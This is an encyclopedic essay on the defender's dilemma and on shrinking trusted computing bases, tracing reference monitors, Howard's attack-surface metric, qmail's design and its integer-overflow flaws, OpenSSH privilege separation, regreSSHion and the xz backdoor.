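# Attack surface reduction and minimal trusted computing bases as answers to the defender's dilemma

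## The defender's dilemma and the proposal to shrink what must be correct

The defender's dilemma is the claim, common in computer security, that an attacker needs to find only one flaw in a system while the defender must remove or block them all. One answer is to minimise the trusted computing base, the part of a system that controls access to whatever needs protection. Engineers keep this part small and concentrate on making it correct, so that the rest can contain mistakes, or even hostile code, without breaking the security requirement. A related practice, attack surface reduction, cuts the number of places where an attacker can reach the system. Minimising the trusted computing base goes back to US military work on shared computers in the early 1970s, and Microsoft engineers popularised attack surface reduction while hardening Windows in the early 2000s. Designers have since applied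 one or both to mail servers, remote-login programs, operating systems, proof checkers and, more recently, software agents that run on AI models.

### One flaw against all of them

*Writing Secure Code*, a manual by Michael Howard and David LeBlanc, includes the heading "The Attacker's Advantage and the Defender's Dilemma", according to O'Reilly's contents list. Lecture slides from the University of Twente reproduce its four principles. The defender must defend every point, while the attacker can choose the weakest. The defender can prepare only for known attacks, while the attacker can look for unknown ones. The defender must be constantly vigilant, while the attacker can strike at any time. The defender must follow the rules, while the attacker can break them. The last two principles concern conduct, which redesigning the software will not change, but a designer can change how many points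 need defending and how many unknown vulnerabilities lie behind each.

Much of the difficulty is logical. A tester can show that a system is insecure with one sequence of inputs that breaks the rules, but showing that it is secure means establishing that no sequence does, and there are far too many to try. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, argued that no observation can show that an arbitrary system is secure. He pointed out that advice of the form "you must do this to be secure" therefore cannot be refuted, because nobody can observe that a system that ignores it is secure. The claim that every secure system needs a small trusted part has the same form, so the useful evidence is comparative, namely whether systems with a smaller trusted part suffer fewer or milder failures.

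Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *Basic Principles of Information Protection*, called the prevention of all unauthorised use "a negative kind of requirement", hard to prove because one must show that one has anticipated every threat. James P. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, described the problem in practice. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one machine, but "tiger teams" of testers had succeeded in every known attempt to break into such systems. Anderson's panel saw limited value in fixing the flaws the teams found, since the fixes gave no assurance that the teams had found them all. The panel also thought that a failed break-in would leave the system's security unknown.

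Ross Anderson quantified the attacker's advantage in *Why Information Security is Hard*. Suppose a large product has 1,000,000 bugs, each of which takes an average of 1,000,000,000 hours of testing to find. Paddy, the attacker, can test for 1,000 hours a year and finds about one bug. Brian, the defender, can test for 10,000,000 hours a year and finds about 10,000. Although Brian has ten thousand times Paddy's resources, the chance that he finds Paddy's bug is only about 1%. (Anderson printed 100,000 bugs and 10%, which do not follow from his own inputs and understate his case.)

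Anderson considered three ways out. Perhaps only 1% of the bugs affect security, in which case Paddy needs a hundred helpers, but their total effort is still far less than Brian's. Perhaps one fix removes a whole class of bugs, as a new compiler might do for stack overflows. Or designers can make the security-critical part small enough for someone to find all its bugs. He noted that people had understood this third option since the early 1970s, but he doubted that it would reach the market soon, because a minimal trusted part makes applications harder to write and platform vendors compete for developers.

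Some practitioners reject the dilemma. Bejtlich (2009), in *Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma*, argued that an intruder inside a monitored network must also avoid every mistake, because the defender needs to detect only one sign of the intrusion to start responding. He conceded that this depends on how much of the network the defenders can see. TaoSecurity's *Incident Detection Paradigms* (2009) adds that intruders who stay briefly and take little are harder to spot, but that both limits help the defender. Gaynor, in *The worst truism in information security*, pointed to measures such as incident response that make attacks less worthwhile without removing any flaws. The criticism applies well to networks, where an intrusion usually takes time to cause a loss. It has less force where the first successful exploit causes the loss immediately, as when an attacker copies a signing key in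 one step.

### Reference monitors and trusted computing bases

James Anderson's panel proposed putting the security decisions in one place, a *reference monitor*. Whenever a program tries to use data, a device or another program, the monitor checks the attempt against a list of what that program's user may do. The panel required any implementation to be tamper-proof, to run on every attempt, and to be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. If designers exempt some programs from the check, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must be tamper-proof and small themselves.

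The panel's example of a failure was GCOS III, an operating system for the HIS 635 computer. The hardware kept each user's program within its own area of memory. To do input or output, though, the program had to call the operating system, most of which ran with the memory check suspended, so the check did not cover every access. If GCOS III as a whole is treated as the reference monitor, then the monitor ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely, and several successful penetration exercises had already shown that it could not protect itself. James Anderson thought that a similar criticism applied to every other commercial system of the day.

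Thirteen years later the US Department of Defense (1985) widened the idea to include systems without a neat central monitor in its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, usually called the Orange Book. A *trusted computing base* (TCB) is all the hardware, software and settings whose failure could break a stated security requirement. The Orange Book's glossary defines it slightly more narrowly, as the mechanisms that enforce a security policy, and lists the parameters that administrators enter, such as a user's clearance, as something else that enforcement depends on. The definition is useful mainly because protection does not depend on anything outside the TCB. The department also warned that a larger TCB is harder to have confidence in, and that adding security to an existing system spreads the TCB over much of it.

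A TCB is always relative to some requirement, so its size can be determined only once that requirement is named. For example, the program that displays a hospital's appointment calendar may be outside the TCB for "patients' records stay secret" but inside the TCB for "appointments appear on the right day".

*Trusted code* is code that can violate the security requirement, whether or not it deserves trust. Newcomers often mistake the term for praise. *Untrusted code* cannot violate the requirement, whatever it does. GCOS III was trusted but, judging by the penetration exercises, thoroughly untrustworthy. A carefully checked arithmetic library may be trustworthy yet untrusted if it runs in a *sandbox* (an environment that limits which resources and channels a program can use) and the requirement does not depend on its results. Moving code out of the TCB leaves its faults in place but prevents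 them from violating that requirement.

Two of the design principles in Saltzer and Schroeder serve this end. *Economy of mechanism* means keeping the design as simple and small as possible, which keeps the trusted code small. This is good advice in any engineering, but they had a reason specific to security. An error that opens an unwanted path to data does not show up in normal use, because normal users do not try improper paths. Someone has to find it by reading the code line by line, which works only if the code is small and simple. *Least privilege* means giving each program only the permissions its job needs, which keeps other code from becoming trusted. It also limits the damage from an accident or an error and shortens the list of programs to audit when somebody suspects misuse. Daniel Bernstein's mail server qmail is a well-known attempt to apply both principles.

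### Attack surface is a different quantity

A system's *attack surface* is the set of entry points, channels and data through which an attacker can interact with it. In *Fending Off Future Attacks by Reducing Attack Surface*, Howard (2003) started from the fact that nobody can predict next year's attacks. A feature that is not running is safe even from attacks that nobody predicted. In a second article, *Attack Surface*, Howard argued that most code will eventually fail, so developers should reduce the amount of code that runs, untrusted users' access to entry points, and the code's privilege.

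Howard also proposed a way to measure attack surface. For Windows he listed 17 kinds of entry point that attackers had used, such as open network sockets, services that run with full system rights, and files with weak access controls. He gave each kind a weight between 0.1 for a low threat and 1.0 for a severe one, then added up the weights of all the entry points in a system. Windows 2000 scored 348.9 and a default installation of Windows Server 2003 scored 173.9, about half. Howard, who worked at Microsoft, was pleased with the result but acknowledged the method's limits. The totals are meaningful only for comparing similar products, and they measure exposure to attack, not the quality of the code. A vendor could also lower the total artificially by routing many functions through a single entry point.

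That last caveat separates attack surface from TCB. Windows XP scored 189.5 on Howard's count, and 124.4 with its firewall on. The firewall blocked some of the ways to reach the operating system code that users' security depends on, but it removed none of that code. The attack surface therefore shrank by about a third while the TCB stayed the same size. An attacker who finds a flaw behind one of the remaining entry points may gain as much as before.

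A system can also have a large attack surface and a small TCB. A server might run fifty network services, each in its own sandbox, on top of a *microkernel*: an operating system kernel, such as seL4, that keeps only basic mechanisms in privileged mode and runs other services as ordinary processes. Attackers then have fifty places to start. Suppose the requirement is that one customer's files never reach another customer, and each service can access only one customer's files. An attacker who takes over a service gets that customer's files but is no closer to anyone else's. For this requirement, the TCB is the microkernel, the hardware and the settings that assign permissions, however many services are exposed to the network.

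### What shrinking can buy

A calculation with assumed, round figures gives a sense of scale, though measured flaw rates vary widely. Assume that code has 0.5 flaws per thousand lines, counting only those that could break the security requirement, and that flaws occur independently, so their number follows a Poisson distribution. If the expected number of flaws is λ, the chance that there are none is e^(−λ).

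| Trusted lines | Flaws per 1,000 lines (assumed) | Expected flaws | Chance of no flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 0.5 | 500 | effectively zero |
| 1,000,000 | 0.05 | 50 | effectively zero |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 5 | about 0.7% |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 0.5 | about 61% |

Cutting the trusted code from a million lines to ten thousand removes 99% of the expected flaws, but the chance that none remain is still under one in a hundred, and an attacker needs only one. Making the flaw rate ten times lower without cutting the code leaves that chance even smaller. Doing both raises it to only 61%. To reach 99% with ten thousand lines, the rate would have to drop to about one flaw per million lines, 500 times lower than the starting assumption. This largely explains why the more ambitious projects turned from testing to mathematical proof.

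The weakest assumption here is that flaws are independent. Some programs are written more carefully than others, so flaws cluster, and for a given average, clustering raises the chance that a program has none. If half of all ten-thousand-line programs had one expected flaw and the other half had nine, the average would still be five, but about 18% of the programs would be free of flaws. The defender would still have to find out which ones. A small TCB may also do worse than the figures in the table, because the code that remains in it tends to be the intricate part, such as memory management and permission checks, which may well contain more flaws per line than the easy code that the designers moved out.

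A trusted part can still be an improvement even if a few flaws remain. In Ross Anderson's model, the attacker's waiting time is inversely proportional to the number of bugs, so after a hundredfold cut, an attacker who used to find one bug a year would find one a century. That holds only if each remaining bug stays as hard to find as before, which seems doubtful when attackers can concentrate on a hundredth of the code. The defender can also concentrate on the smaller code, and in Anderson's model has more hours to search it.

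### Five premises

The proposal amounts to an argument, whose conclusion is that a stated security requirement holds whatever the untrusted parts do. It needs five premises:

1. Confinement: untrusted parts act only through interfaces that the trusted part controls.
2. Correctness: the trusted part has no relevant flaw.
3. Specification: the rules that the trusted part enforces capture what users need.
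4. Platform: the hardware and the tools, such as compilers, behave as the designers assumed.
5. Permitted effects: nothing that the rules allow the untrusted part to do violates the requirement.

Suppose that all five hold and that a hostile program runs in the untrusted part. The program can affect protected things only by asking the trusted part (confinement), which grants only requests that the rules allow (correctness and platform). No allowed request, or series of them, breaks the requirement (permitted effects), and the rules protect what the users actually care about (specification). This reasoning doesn't require anyone to read the hostile program.

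The argument fails if any premise is false, so the defender faces the same dilemma again, with the attacker looking for one false premise. Someone who is 90% confident of each premise, given the ones before it, should be only 59% confident of all five. Still, five claims about a small part of a system are much easier to investigate than one claim about a million lines of code.

Confinement depends on what Saltzer and Schroeder called complete mediation, the rule that the system checks every access to every object for authority. They applied the rule to start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal operation, and they distrusted systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, since the permission may have changed. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, the full tutorial containing the principles, defines "confinement" in an older and narrower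 sense, as letting a borrowed program use data while ensuring that the program cannot release it. This is harder than checking requests, because programs can communicate through mechanisms that were not designed for communication. The Department of Defense described one such covert channel, in which one process varies its use of processor time and another reads the signal in its own response times.

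A trusted part can be correct and still enforce the wrong rules. Ross Anderson, in *Security Engineering*, observed that people often protect the wrong things, or protect the right things in the wrong way. Work on correctness will not reveal such mistakes, because correctness means agreement with a *specification*, a precise statement of what the system must do, and the mistakes are in the specification.

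James Anderson wrote that the reference monitor depends on hardware that works or tolerates faults, reliable identification of users, and physical protection of machines and communication lines. He reported that hardware faults had so far had little effect on security, apart from a few isolated incidents. He worried more about the tools used to build a secure system, and wrote that the builder must either certify that the compiler contains no hidden "trap doors" or have some independent way to check its output.

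Permitted effects and specification are easy to confuse, since in both cases the trusted part follows its rules exactly and harm still results. With permitted effects, the rules may suit the users perfectly well and still leave room for abuse. A mail program has to be able to send mail, and any message it sends could contain a secret. The Department of Defense described a classic form of this problem when it defined a Trojan horse as a useful program with hidden functions that exploit the legitimate authorisations of the process that invokes it. Its example was a program that secretly copies a sensitive file for the program's author. The user has a right to make every access in that attack, so even a flawless monitor allows it.

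One remedy is to restrict what programs may do. The Bell–LaPadula model, a mathematical account of military secrecy rules from the 1970s, lets a program write only to places at least as secret as the program's own security level. A Trojan horse that reads a secret file therefore cannot copy it anywhere less secret. But the rule also stops a legitimate program from writing an unclassified summary of a classified report, so the model exempts certain "trusted subjects", whose code must then be correct.

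## Trusted code and least privilege: the case of qmail

Daniel Bernstein began writing qmail in December 1995 because he was sick of the security holes in Sendmail, then the most popular mail transfer agent on the internet. A mail transfer agent is the server program that accepts messages from local users and other servers and delivers them. It takes input from strangers and handles everybody's mail, so a flaw in it can do serious damage. In *Some thoughts on security after ten years of qmail 1.0*, Bernstein (2007) assessed which of his precautions had worked and concluded that some, including his work on least privilege, had accomplished nothing.

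### Fewer bugs, less code, less trusted code

Bernstein imagines a computer with 10,000N words of code and, on average, one bug in every N words. It has about 10,000 bugs, many of them presumably security holes. He sees three ways to make progress: lower the bug rate, do the same job with less code, or arrange the system so that it trusts less of the code. If bugs are spread evenly, the number in trusted code is the bug rate times the amount of code times the trusted share, so a tenfold cut in each leaves a thousandth of the original number. A small trusted part also makes it practical to use methods of removing bugs that would take too much work on the whole system.

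Bernstein compared the sizes of qmail and Sendmail by counting words of code rather than lines. He removed the comments, then counted each name, number and remaining symbol as one word, so long names and extra spacing did not affect the total. By this count qmail 1.03, released in June 1998, had 124,540 words, and Sendmail 8.9.0, released a month earlier, had 232,188. Bernstein knew of four bugs in the qmail 1.0 releases, while Sendmail's release notes listed hundreds in the three versions he compared.

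Since qmail was a little over half the size of Sendmail, size explains only a small part of that gap. The rest must come from a lower bug rate or from differences in what people counted as a bug. An outside list, *The known problems with Dan Bernstein's qmail*, includes faults such as a failure to build with newer versions of a standard library, but no security holes. Bortzmeyer (2010), in *Quelques pensées de Bernstein sur la sécurité*, complained that Bernstein compared himself only with Sendmail and ignored qmail's competitors Postfix, Exim and Courier. The complaint is fair, because beating Sendmail does not show which of qmail's features made the difference.

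Bernstein attributed qmail's low bug rate partly to its structure. Large parts of qmail run as separate processes that cannot access each other's variables, so there are fewer ways for one piece of code to accidentally corrupt another's data. The internal files have a very simple format, so qmail needs little code to interpret them.

Bernstein reduced the amount of code mainly by using what the operating system already provided. One example is how qmail handles the file in which a Unix user tells the mail server to forward messages or run a program on each one. Sendmail ran with full system rights, so it needed its own code to check whether the user was allowed to read that file, which might be a link to another user's private file. It also had to keep track of whose instructions they were until it acted on them. Bernstein recalled discovering, about twenty years earlier, that Sendmail had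 occasionally run his program under another user's identity. In qmail, each delivery uses an extra process, a small program called qmail-local that runs under the recipient's identity from the start. The operating system then checks the file permissions and assigns the right identity to any program that qmail-local runs, as it would for any other process.

Bernstein also used the filesystem as a database. Sendmail kept its mailing lists together in an "aliases file" and needed considerable code to parse it. In qmail, the delivery instructions for a list named "efd-friends" are the contents of a file called .qmail-efd-friends, so qmail looks them up by opening that file. However, he stored the domains that a server accepts mail for as lines in one file, because he feared that a directory with thousands of entries would be slow. He later called this stupid, since he had never measured the problem.

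The operating system's permission checks and filesystem were already in the TCB for any requirement about users' files. Reusing them doesn't make the operating system more reliable, but it adds nothing to the TCB, whereas a second copy of the same logic in the mail server would add code that can fail.

### What the guarantee covered

In March 1997 Bernstein offered $500 to the first person to publish a verifiable security hole in the current qmail release, and he raised the offer to $1,000 in 2007. He guaranteed that users could not exploit qmail to steal or corrupt other users' data. *The qmail security guarantee* excluded problems outside qmail, such as bugs in the operating system, in network protocols, or in programs that users run from their own delivery files. It also excluded denial-of-service attacks, which make a server unusable without exposing data, because Bernstein said every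 mail server suffers from them. The 2007 paper adds that the guarantee did not cover encryption of messages in transit.

Nobody had collected the prize offered in qmail's security guarantee by 2007. Bortzmeyer thought this proved little, because an unclaimed prize may reflect a lack of interest and because the author of the software writes the rules and judges the entries. Still, the guarantee was useful because, unlike most security claims, it stated a requirement precisely enough for a stranger to try to show that qmail violated it.

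### The argument against least privilege

Bernstein originally followed Saltzer and Schroeder's advice closely. Only two qmail programs ran as root, the Unix account with full rights over the machine, and he split much of the remaining work among programs that did not trust each other. He boasted in the documentation that an intruder who took over several of these programs still could not take over the system.

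By 2007 Bernstein thought he had been measuring the wrong thing. An attacker who seizes qmail-remote, the program that sends mail to other servers, does not become root but can steal and alter the system's outgoing mail. Although the trusted computing base for keeping attackers from becoming root was small, the one for keeping them from reading or changing other people's mail included almost all of qmail. Since users care about their mail, Bernstein concluded that least privilege was "fundamentally wrong". It might reduce the damage from some security holes, he argued, but it almost never fixed them.

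Bernstein's main example came from the Netscape web browser. *A Secure Environment for Untrusted Helper Applications* (Goldberg, Wagner and colleagues, 1996) described a tool that intercepted and filtered a program's dangerous requests to the operating system. The tool could confine Netscape's "DNS helper", which looked up the numerical addresses of websites, so that the helper could not touch the local disk. In 2002 a bug was found in the library that such programs used for lookups. Without access to the disk, an attacker could use the bug to take over the helper, change all the later addresses that Netscape received, and steal the user's web connections. Bernstein pointed out that bugs in the helper could violate the user's security requirements with or without the confinement, so someone still had to fix them.

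The example shows that removing unneeded permissions from code does not necessarily make it untrusted, but removing them can still be useful. Effective confinement takes the helper out of the TCB for the requirement "a website cannot read my files", because an attacker who takes over the helper still cannot access the disk. The helper stays in the TCB for another reasonable requirement, "a website cannot redirect my connections".

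Limiting damage also matters when code remains trusted, because expected loss depends on both how often attackers succeed and how much they gain each time. Bernstein's measure counts only holes, so making a hole less harmful doesn't improve the score. Ignoring harm would be reasonable if the holes were about to disappear, but several commenters on Schneier's *Thoughts on the Security of qmail* (2007) said that nobody can know their code is perfect and that they would restrict it anyway.

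A case from 2026 supports both sides. In *We Asked Claude to Audit Sagredo's qmail*, Pham (2026) described a flaw in a popular modified version of qmail that let a remote attacker run commands through qmail-remote. Anthropic's model Claude found the flaw in an audit that took 101 minutes, according to Calif, the firm that published the report. The mistake was in a feature that other developers added in 2024, not in Bernstein's own code. The attacker could read queued messages and redirect deliveries, much as Bernstein had imagined nineteen years earlier. But the commands ran under qmail-remote's limited account, so the attacker would need another weakness to become root.

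Bernstein makes a better argument in the slides for his 2007 talk, that his effort to minimise privilege had distracted him from eliminating trusted code. A programmer who has removed every permission a program does not need may feel finished, even though the permissions it does need are enough to do the user serious harm.

### The jpegtopnm sandbox

He recommended instead starting with the security requirement and asking how a program could violate it if an attacker took complete control of the program. His example was jpegtopnm, a Unix program that reads a compressed JPEG image, writes it out as a bitmap and exits. Such decoders are complicated and often process files from strangers. In an ordinary setup, a hijacked decoder can do whatever the user who started it can do.

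Bernstein's sandbox needs only standard Unix tools. The process starts with root's rights, which it needs to set up its own restrictions, and already has two channels open, one for reading the JPEG and one for writing the bitmap. It then takes these steps:

1. It sets its allowance of new files and network connections to zero. The two open channels continue to work.
2. It moves into an empty directory and makes that directory the whole of the filesystem that it can see.
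3. It picks a user identity that no other process is meant to use, for instance by adding its process number to a fixed base.
4. It kills anything that happens to be running under that identity, and checks that this worked.
5. It switches to the new identity, which gives up root's rights and prevents it from stopping or inspecting other users' processes.
6. It sets its allowance of new processes to zero, so that it cannot start helpers.
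7. It caps its use of memory and other resources.
8. Only now does it run the decoder.

Suppose a malicious JPEG exploits a bug and gives the attacker complete control of the decoder. The attacker can now choose the bitmap, but could already do that by sending an ordinary JPEG of the desired picture. The attacker can still exploit the bug, but the hijacked program can do only what the user's requirement already allowed the sender to do, so jpegtopnm is no longer trusted.

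Of the five premises, steps 1 to 7 establish confinement, and the observation about bitmaps establishes permitted effects. Bernstein stated the assumptions behind both: the operating system has no severe bugs, the processor does not leak secrets between processes (he called this debatable), and the user does not mind if the sender of a picture controls all of it.

A working decoder always writes a well-formed bitmap, but an attacker who controls the decoder can write any bytes. If the program that displays the picture mishandles malformed bitmaps, the attacker still gains something. That program therefore stays in the TCB and has to treat its input as hostile. In a comment on LWN's *Daniel Bernstein: ten years of qmail security* (2007), a reader recommended checking the output of a confined component before using it. This is much easier for a bitmap than for a JPEG because the bitmap format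 is so simple.

This sandbox uses the same mechanisms as least privilege but has to meet a stricter standard, a difference some of Schneier's readers missed. Least privilege limits a program to the permissions its job requires. The DNS helper's job requires it to answer questions about every website, so it can meet that standard and still harm the user. Bernstein also requires the remaining permissions to be harmless, which for the helper would mean that data from one source could not alter the answers about another.

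The technique works best on code that handles data from a single source. A mail program's list of message subjects combines data from many senders, and a bug in code that processes the whole list could let one sender alter another's entry. Bernstein advised processing each subject separately, in its own sandbox if necessary, and combining them at the last moment, so that only the combining code needs to be correct. Ariel Berkman followed his suggestions and rebuilt the picture viewer xloadimage as a chain of filters like jpegtopnm, each easy to confine.

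None of qmail's own code ran in such a sandbox. Bernstein admitted that bugs anywhere in it could have been security holes, and said that qmail had survived by having very few bugs. Its record is therefore evidence for careful programming and for writing less code, but only weak evidence about the benefits of a small TCB. Luck may also have played a part, since qmail had only four known bugs. If one bug in ten were a security hole (an assumed figure), four bugs would include at least one hole about a third of the time.

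### The memory limit

A candidate for that hole appeared in May 2005, when *64 bit qmail fun* (Guninski, 2005) reported three flaws in how qmail handled very large numbers. The code stored the lengths of pieces of text in 32 bits, which can count to about 4.3 billion. A length that exceeds the maximum wraps round to a small number, and the program may then reserve too little memory and write past the end of it. An attacker could trigger the flaws only on a 64-bit machine that gave a single qmail process more than four gigabytes of memory.

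Bernstein denied the claim on his guarantee page. He wrote that nobody gives gigabytes of memory to each copy of qmail-smtpd, the program that receives mail from the network, so lengths would always fit comfortably into 32 bits. His 2007 paper is more candid and describes the overflow as the closest that qmail had come to a security hole. Although he wrote on the slides that the memory limit that prevented it was "pure luck", he did not change the code.

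Fifteen years later, the security company Qualys rediscovered the flaws during an audit and reported in *Remote Code Execution in qmail* (2020) that the same faulty code also ran in qmail-local. Every qmail package its researchers examined limited the memory of qmail-smtpd, but none limited qmail-local, which processes messages from strangers. One enormous message to a default installation on Debian, a widely used version of Linux, let the researchers run commands as any user except root and a few system accounts. The attack needed about eight gigabytes of memory, an ordinary amount for a server by then.

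Least privilege limited the damage here. Because qmail-local runs as the recipient and never as root, the attacker could not use it to seize the whole machine directly. But the attacker could still take over another user's account, which Bernstein had given in 1997 as his example of a security hole.

Bernstein replied that his page had mentioned the assumption about array lengths for many years. He said he ran every qmail service with a memory limit of about 12 megabytes and recommended the same to others. The next day, Qualys told Guninski that Bernstein had not paid the reward, because he thought the vulnerability was in the operating system's startup scripts and not in qmail.

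This defence has some merit. Qualys agreed that a low memory limit on every service blocks all three flaws, so the claim that qmail is safe if each process has little memory still held. But hardly anyone installing qmail could have known that the claim carried this condition. Guninski (2020), in *Short notes on qmail security guarantee*, objected that the installation instructions did not mention memory limits. Solar Designer (2020), a security developer who replied to him on the same mailing list, searched the files of qmail 1.03 and found no mention of them either. The only mention he found was in the denial of 2005, which named only the qmail-smtpd component. Meanwhile, qmail's home page advertised "No random limits" as a feature of its mailing lists.

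Bernstein's response to a bug in another of his programs also counts against him. In 2009 Matthew Dempsky found a bug in djbdns, Bernstein's package for looking up internet names. It mattered only to people who published data from an untrusted third party, which the documentation discouraged. Bernstein (2009), in *djbdns 1.05 AXFRed Subdomain Overwrite*, still called the bug a security hole, because it broke the expected policy "in a reasonable situation", and paid Dempsky $1,000. By that standard, a default installation from a major Linux distributor is surely a reasonable situation too.

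The assumption also became less reliable as hardware changed, even though the code stayed the same. When qmail appeared, most computers were 32-bit machines, on which no process can address more than four gigabytes, so the hardware enforced the limit. As 64-bit machines with plenty of memory became common, the limit had to be set in the startup scripts. Those scripts became part of qmail's TCB, which includes settings as well as code, but their maintainers had no reason to think that a missing line could expose users' accounts.

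A guarantee that rests on assumptions can still be useful if the people responsible for meeting those assumptions know about them. But they may forget, so it is safer for the program to check. Zalewski (2020), another participant in the discussion, argued that a developer whose software is secure only under unusual constraints must confirm at runtime that they hold, and otherwise cannot blame the users. Similarly, Qualys' patch for the 2005 flaws added four lines to qmail's memory allocator so that it rejects any request above a fixed size.

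## Privilege separation in OpenSSH

Each qmail program does one fixed job, so it can run under one fixed account. A remote-login server is harder to divide. Each connection starts with an unauthenticated client and may end with a logged-in user who can run any command. In between, the server has to read the password database and act as root. OpenSSH, the free software that most Unix servers use for encrypted remote login, did all of this in one process until 2002, so a single flaw could let someone who had not logged in take control of the whole machine.

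*Privilege separation* splits a program into a small privileged process, the *monitor*, and an unprivileged process that must request privileged operations from the monitor. Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003) divided the OpenSSH server this way in *Preventing Privilege Escalation*. Putting the old server in a sandbox would not have helped much. As they pointed out, a sandbox run by the operating system has no information about whether a user has logged in, so it must always allow whatever a logged-in user might need.

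### One login, step by step

The server program, sshd, waits for connections and forks (makes a copy of itself) for each one. The copy keeps root's rights and acts as the monitor. It forks an unprivileged child, which restricts its filesystem to an empty directory where it cannot create files and switches to an account that nothing else uses. OpenSSH's *README.privsep* (2005) recommends the directory /var/empty and a locked account named "sshd".

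Only then does the server start reading from the network. The child handles all network data, including decryption and decompression, and sends requests to the monitor over a private channel. The monitor accepts only the requests that suit the current stage of the login:

| Stage | Requests the monitor accepts | What the child gets back |
|---|---|---|
| Key exchange | Mathematical parameters, once | Numbers from a file the child cannot open |
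| Key exchange | Signature with the server's private key, once | The signature |
| Naming the user | Lookup of a user name | Whether that user may log in |
| Authentication | Check of a password, or of a public key and signature | Success or failure |
| After login | New terminal, or a signature when the keys are renewed | An open terminal, or the signature |

If the child sends any other request, the monitor exits.

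The signature request shows how the designers decided what could cross the boundary. The server proves its identity by using the machine's private key to sign a hash (a short digest) of everything the two sides have exchanged. If the child held that key, anyone who took over the child could copy it and impersonate the server from anywhere until an administrator replaced it. The child therefore submits the hash to the monitor and receives only the signature. The monitor has not seen the network traffic, so an attacker who controls the child could presumably still submit a hash from a conversation with somebody else and impersonate the server in that one conversation. But each connection yields only one such signature before login, and the attacker can get no more once the flaw is fixed.

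The monitor also determines whether the login succeeds. It stores the user name it looked up and checks the password itself. A hijacked child may behave as if the user had logged in, but JFrog's *Examining OpenSSH Sandboxing and Privilege Separation* explains that the server grants access only if the monitor has authenticated the user.

After a successful login, the child must run as the user, but Unix lets only root change a process's identity freely. The child therefore packs up the connection's state, including the encryption keys, packet counters and any unprocessed data, and exits. The monitor starts a new process, which switches to the user's account before unpacking the state, so that unpacking corrupted data cannot harm the monitor. Provos and colleagues considered keeping the first child to handle encryption and starting a second for the user's commands. They thought this would add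 little security, since someone who has logged in can already run commands as that user. It might help on servers that restrict which commands a user may run.

An attacker who takes over the first child without logging in cannot open the password database or interfere with other sessions. The child serves only one connection, so it holds nobody else's data. This comes close to the standard Bernstein set for untrusted code, although he objected to least privilege. It falls short because the child can still use up the server's resources and connect to other machines on the local network, some of which may trust the server's address. The child can also make system calls, so the protection depends on the kernel handling hostile calls safely.

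OpenSSH 5.9 reduced that last exposure with a second layer of confinement. According to JFrog, a filter on Linux makes the child's attempts to open files fail and kills the child if it makes a system call not on the filter's list. The filter also stops the child from making new areas of memory executable, a step many exploits need.

### How much code lost its privileges

Provos and colleagues counted 17,589 lines of code (68%) that ran without special privileges after the split and 8,391 (32%) that ran with them. These figures include parts of the cryptographic library OpenSSL and the compression library zlib. About three quarters of OpenSSH's own code ran without special privileges. The split required changing about 950 of the 44,000 existing lines and adding about 3,000. The 44,000 presumably include programs other than the server, such as the client. The split had no significant effect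 on speed; an uncompressed login took 0.774 seconds instead of 0.767.

The designers inferred from the line counts that two thirds of newly found or introduced bugs would not let an attacker gain privileges. They called this a "back of the envelope" estimate and said it assumed that bugs are spread fairly evenly through the code. That assumption could be wrong in either direction. Code that parses untrusted data may contain more exploitable bugs than average, in which case moving it to the unprivileged child helps more than the line count suggests. But the privileged parent still makes the access decisions, and a mistake there can let an attacker in without any memory corruption.

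Even if the assumption holds, a third of the code is enough to make flaws likely. At the first section's assumed rate of 0.5 relevant flaws per thousand lines, 8,391 lines would contain about four flaws, and the chance of none would be about 1.5%. That chance is much higher than the roughly two in a million for all 25,980 lines, but it is still too low to call the server secure.

Real flaws give a better test. Provos and colleagues listed five that would have given an attacker root's rights in the old design:

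- An integer overflow in code meant to detect an attack on the older SSH-1 protocol, which a stranger could exploit.
- A memory error in zlib, which might have let a stranger in and which no audit of OpenSSH's own code could have found.
- A flaw in challenge-response authentication, also open to strangers.
- An off-by-one error in the code that manages channels within a connection, which required a login.
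- A bug in passing on tickets for the Kerberos authentication system, which also required a login.

Privilege separation contains all five flaws. The first three confine an attacker who has not logged in to the restricted child process, and the last two give users only the rights they already had. If each flaw had a 68% chance of being in unprivileged code, all five would be there about 14% of the time, so the list is consistent with the designers' estimate, and five flaws are too few to show that it was too low. The designers also chose the examples. Flaws that were unknown when they wrote the code are more persuasive, because the designers could not have drawn the privilege boundary to contain them.

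### Flaws on both sides of the boundary

A later flaw, CVE-2023-25136, occurred in the unprivileged child. OpenSSH 9.1 could free the same memory twice before login, an error that attackers can sometimes use to take control of a program. When JFrog's researchers triggered the flaw, the child made a system call that the filter did not allow, and the kernel killed it. An attacker who did take control would still have been unable to make most system calls and would have needed another flaw to gain privileges.

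In July 2024 Qualys disclosed CVE-2024-6387, a flaw in the privileged part that it named regreSSHion. The server gives a client 120 seconds by default to log in. When the time ran out, an alarm interrupted the privileged process and ran code that wrote to the system log. On Linux systems with the common GNU C library, that code could allocate memory. If the alarm arrived during another memory allocation, the second allocation could corrupt the records of the first. An attacker who got the timing right could run commands as root. On a 32-bit system, Qualys needed about 10,000 attempts on average to get the timing right, which took three to four hours. Getting root access took six to eight hours on average, because the attacker also had to guess where the C library was in memory, and the guess was right only about half the time. OpenSSH had fixed the same kind of flaw in 2006, but a developer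 accidentally removed the protection in 2020 while reorganising the logging code.

Privilege separation had moved most of the code out of the privileged process, as its designers had promised, but this bug was in the code that remained there. The attacker did not have to take over the unprivileged child first, so confining the child made no difference.

### The xz backdoor

The backdoor that Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found in March 2024 was in liblzma, a compression library from the xz project, not in OpenSSH's own code. He noticed that logins on a test machine were taking about half a second longer than they should, and traced the delay to the library. Someone using the name Jia Tan had spent about two years gaining the trust of the project's maintainer, and then released two versions of the library containing hidden code.

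OpenSSH does not use liblzma, but Debian, Fedora and some other Linux distributions had modified sshd to notify systemd, the program that starts and supervises services, when the server was ready. The change linked sshd to systemd's library, which loaded liblzma. Once loaded into sshd, the hidden code replaced a function that checks cryptographic signatures. Anyone with the attacker's private key could have run commands as root without logging in. Freund found the code before it had spread much beyond test versions of the distributions.

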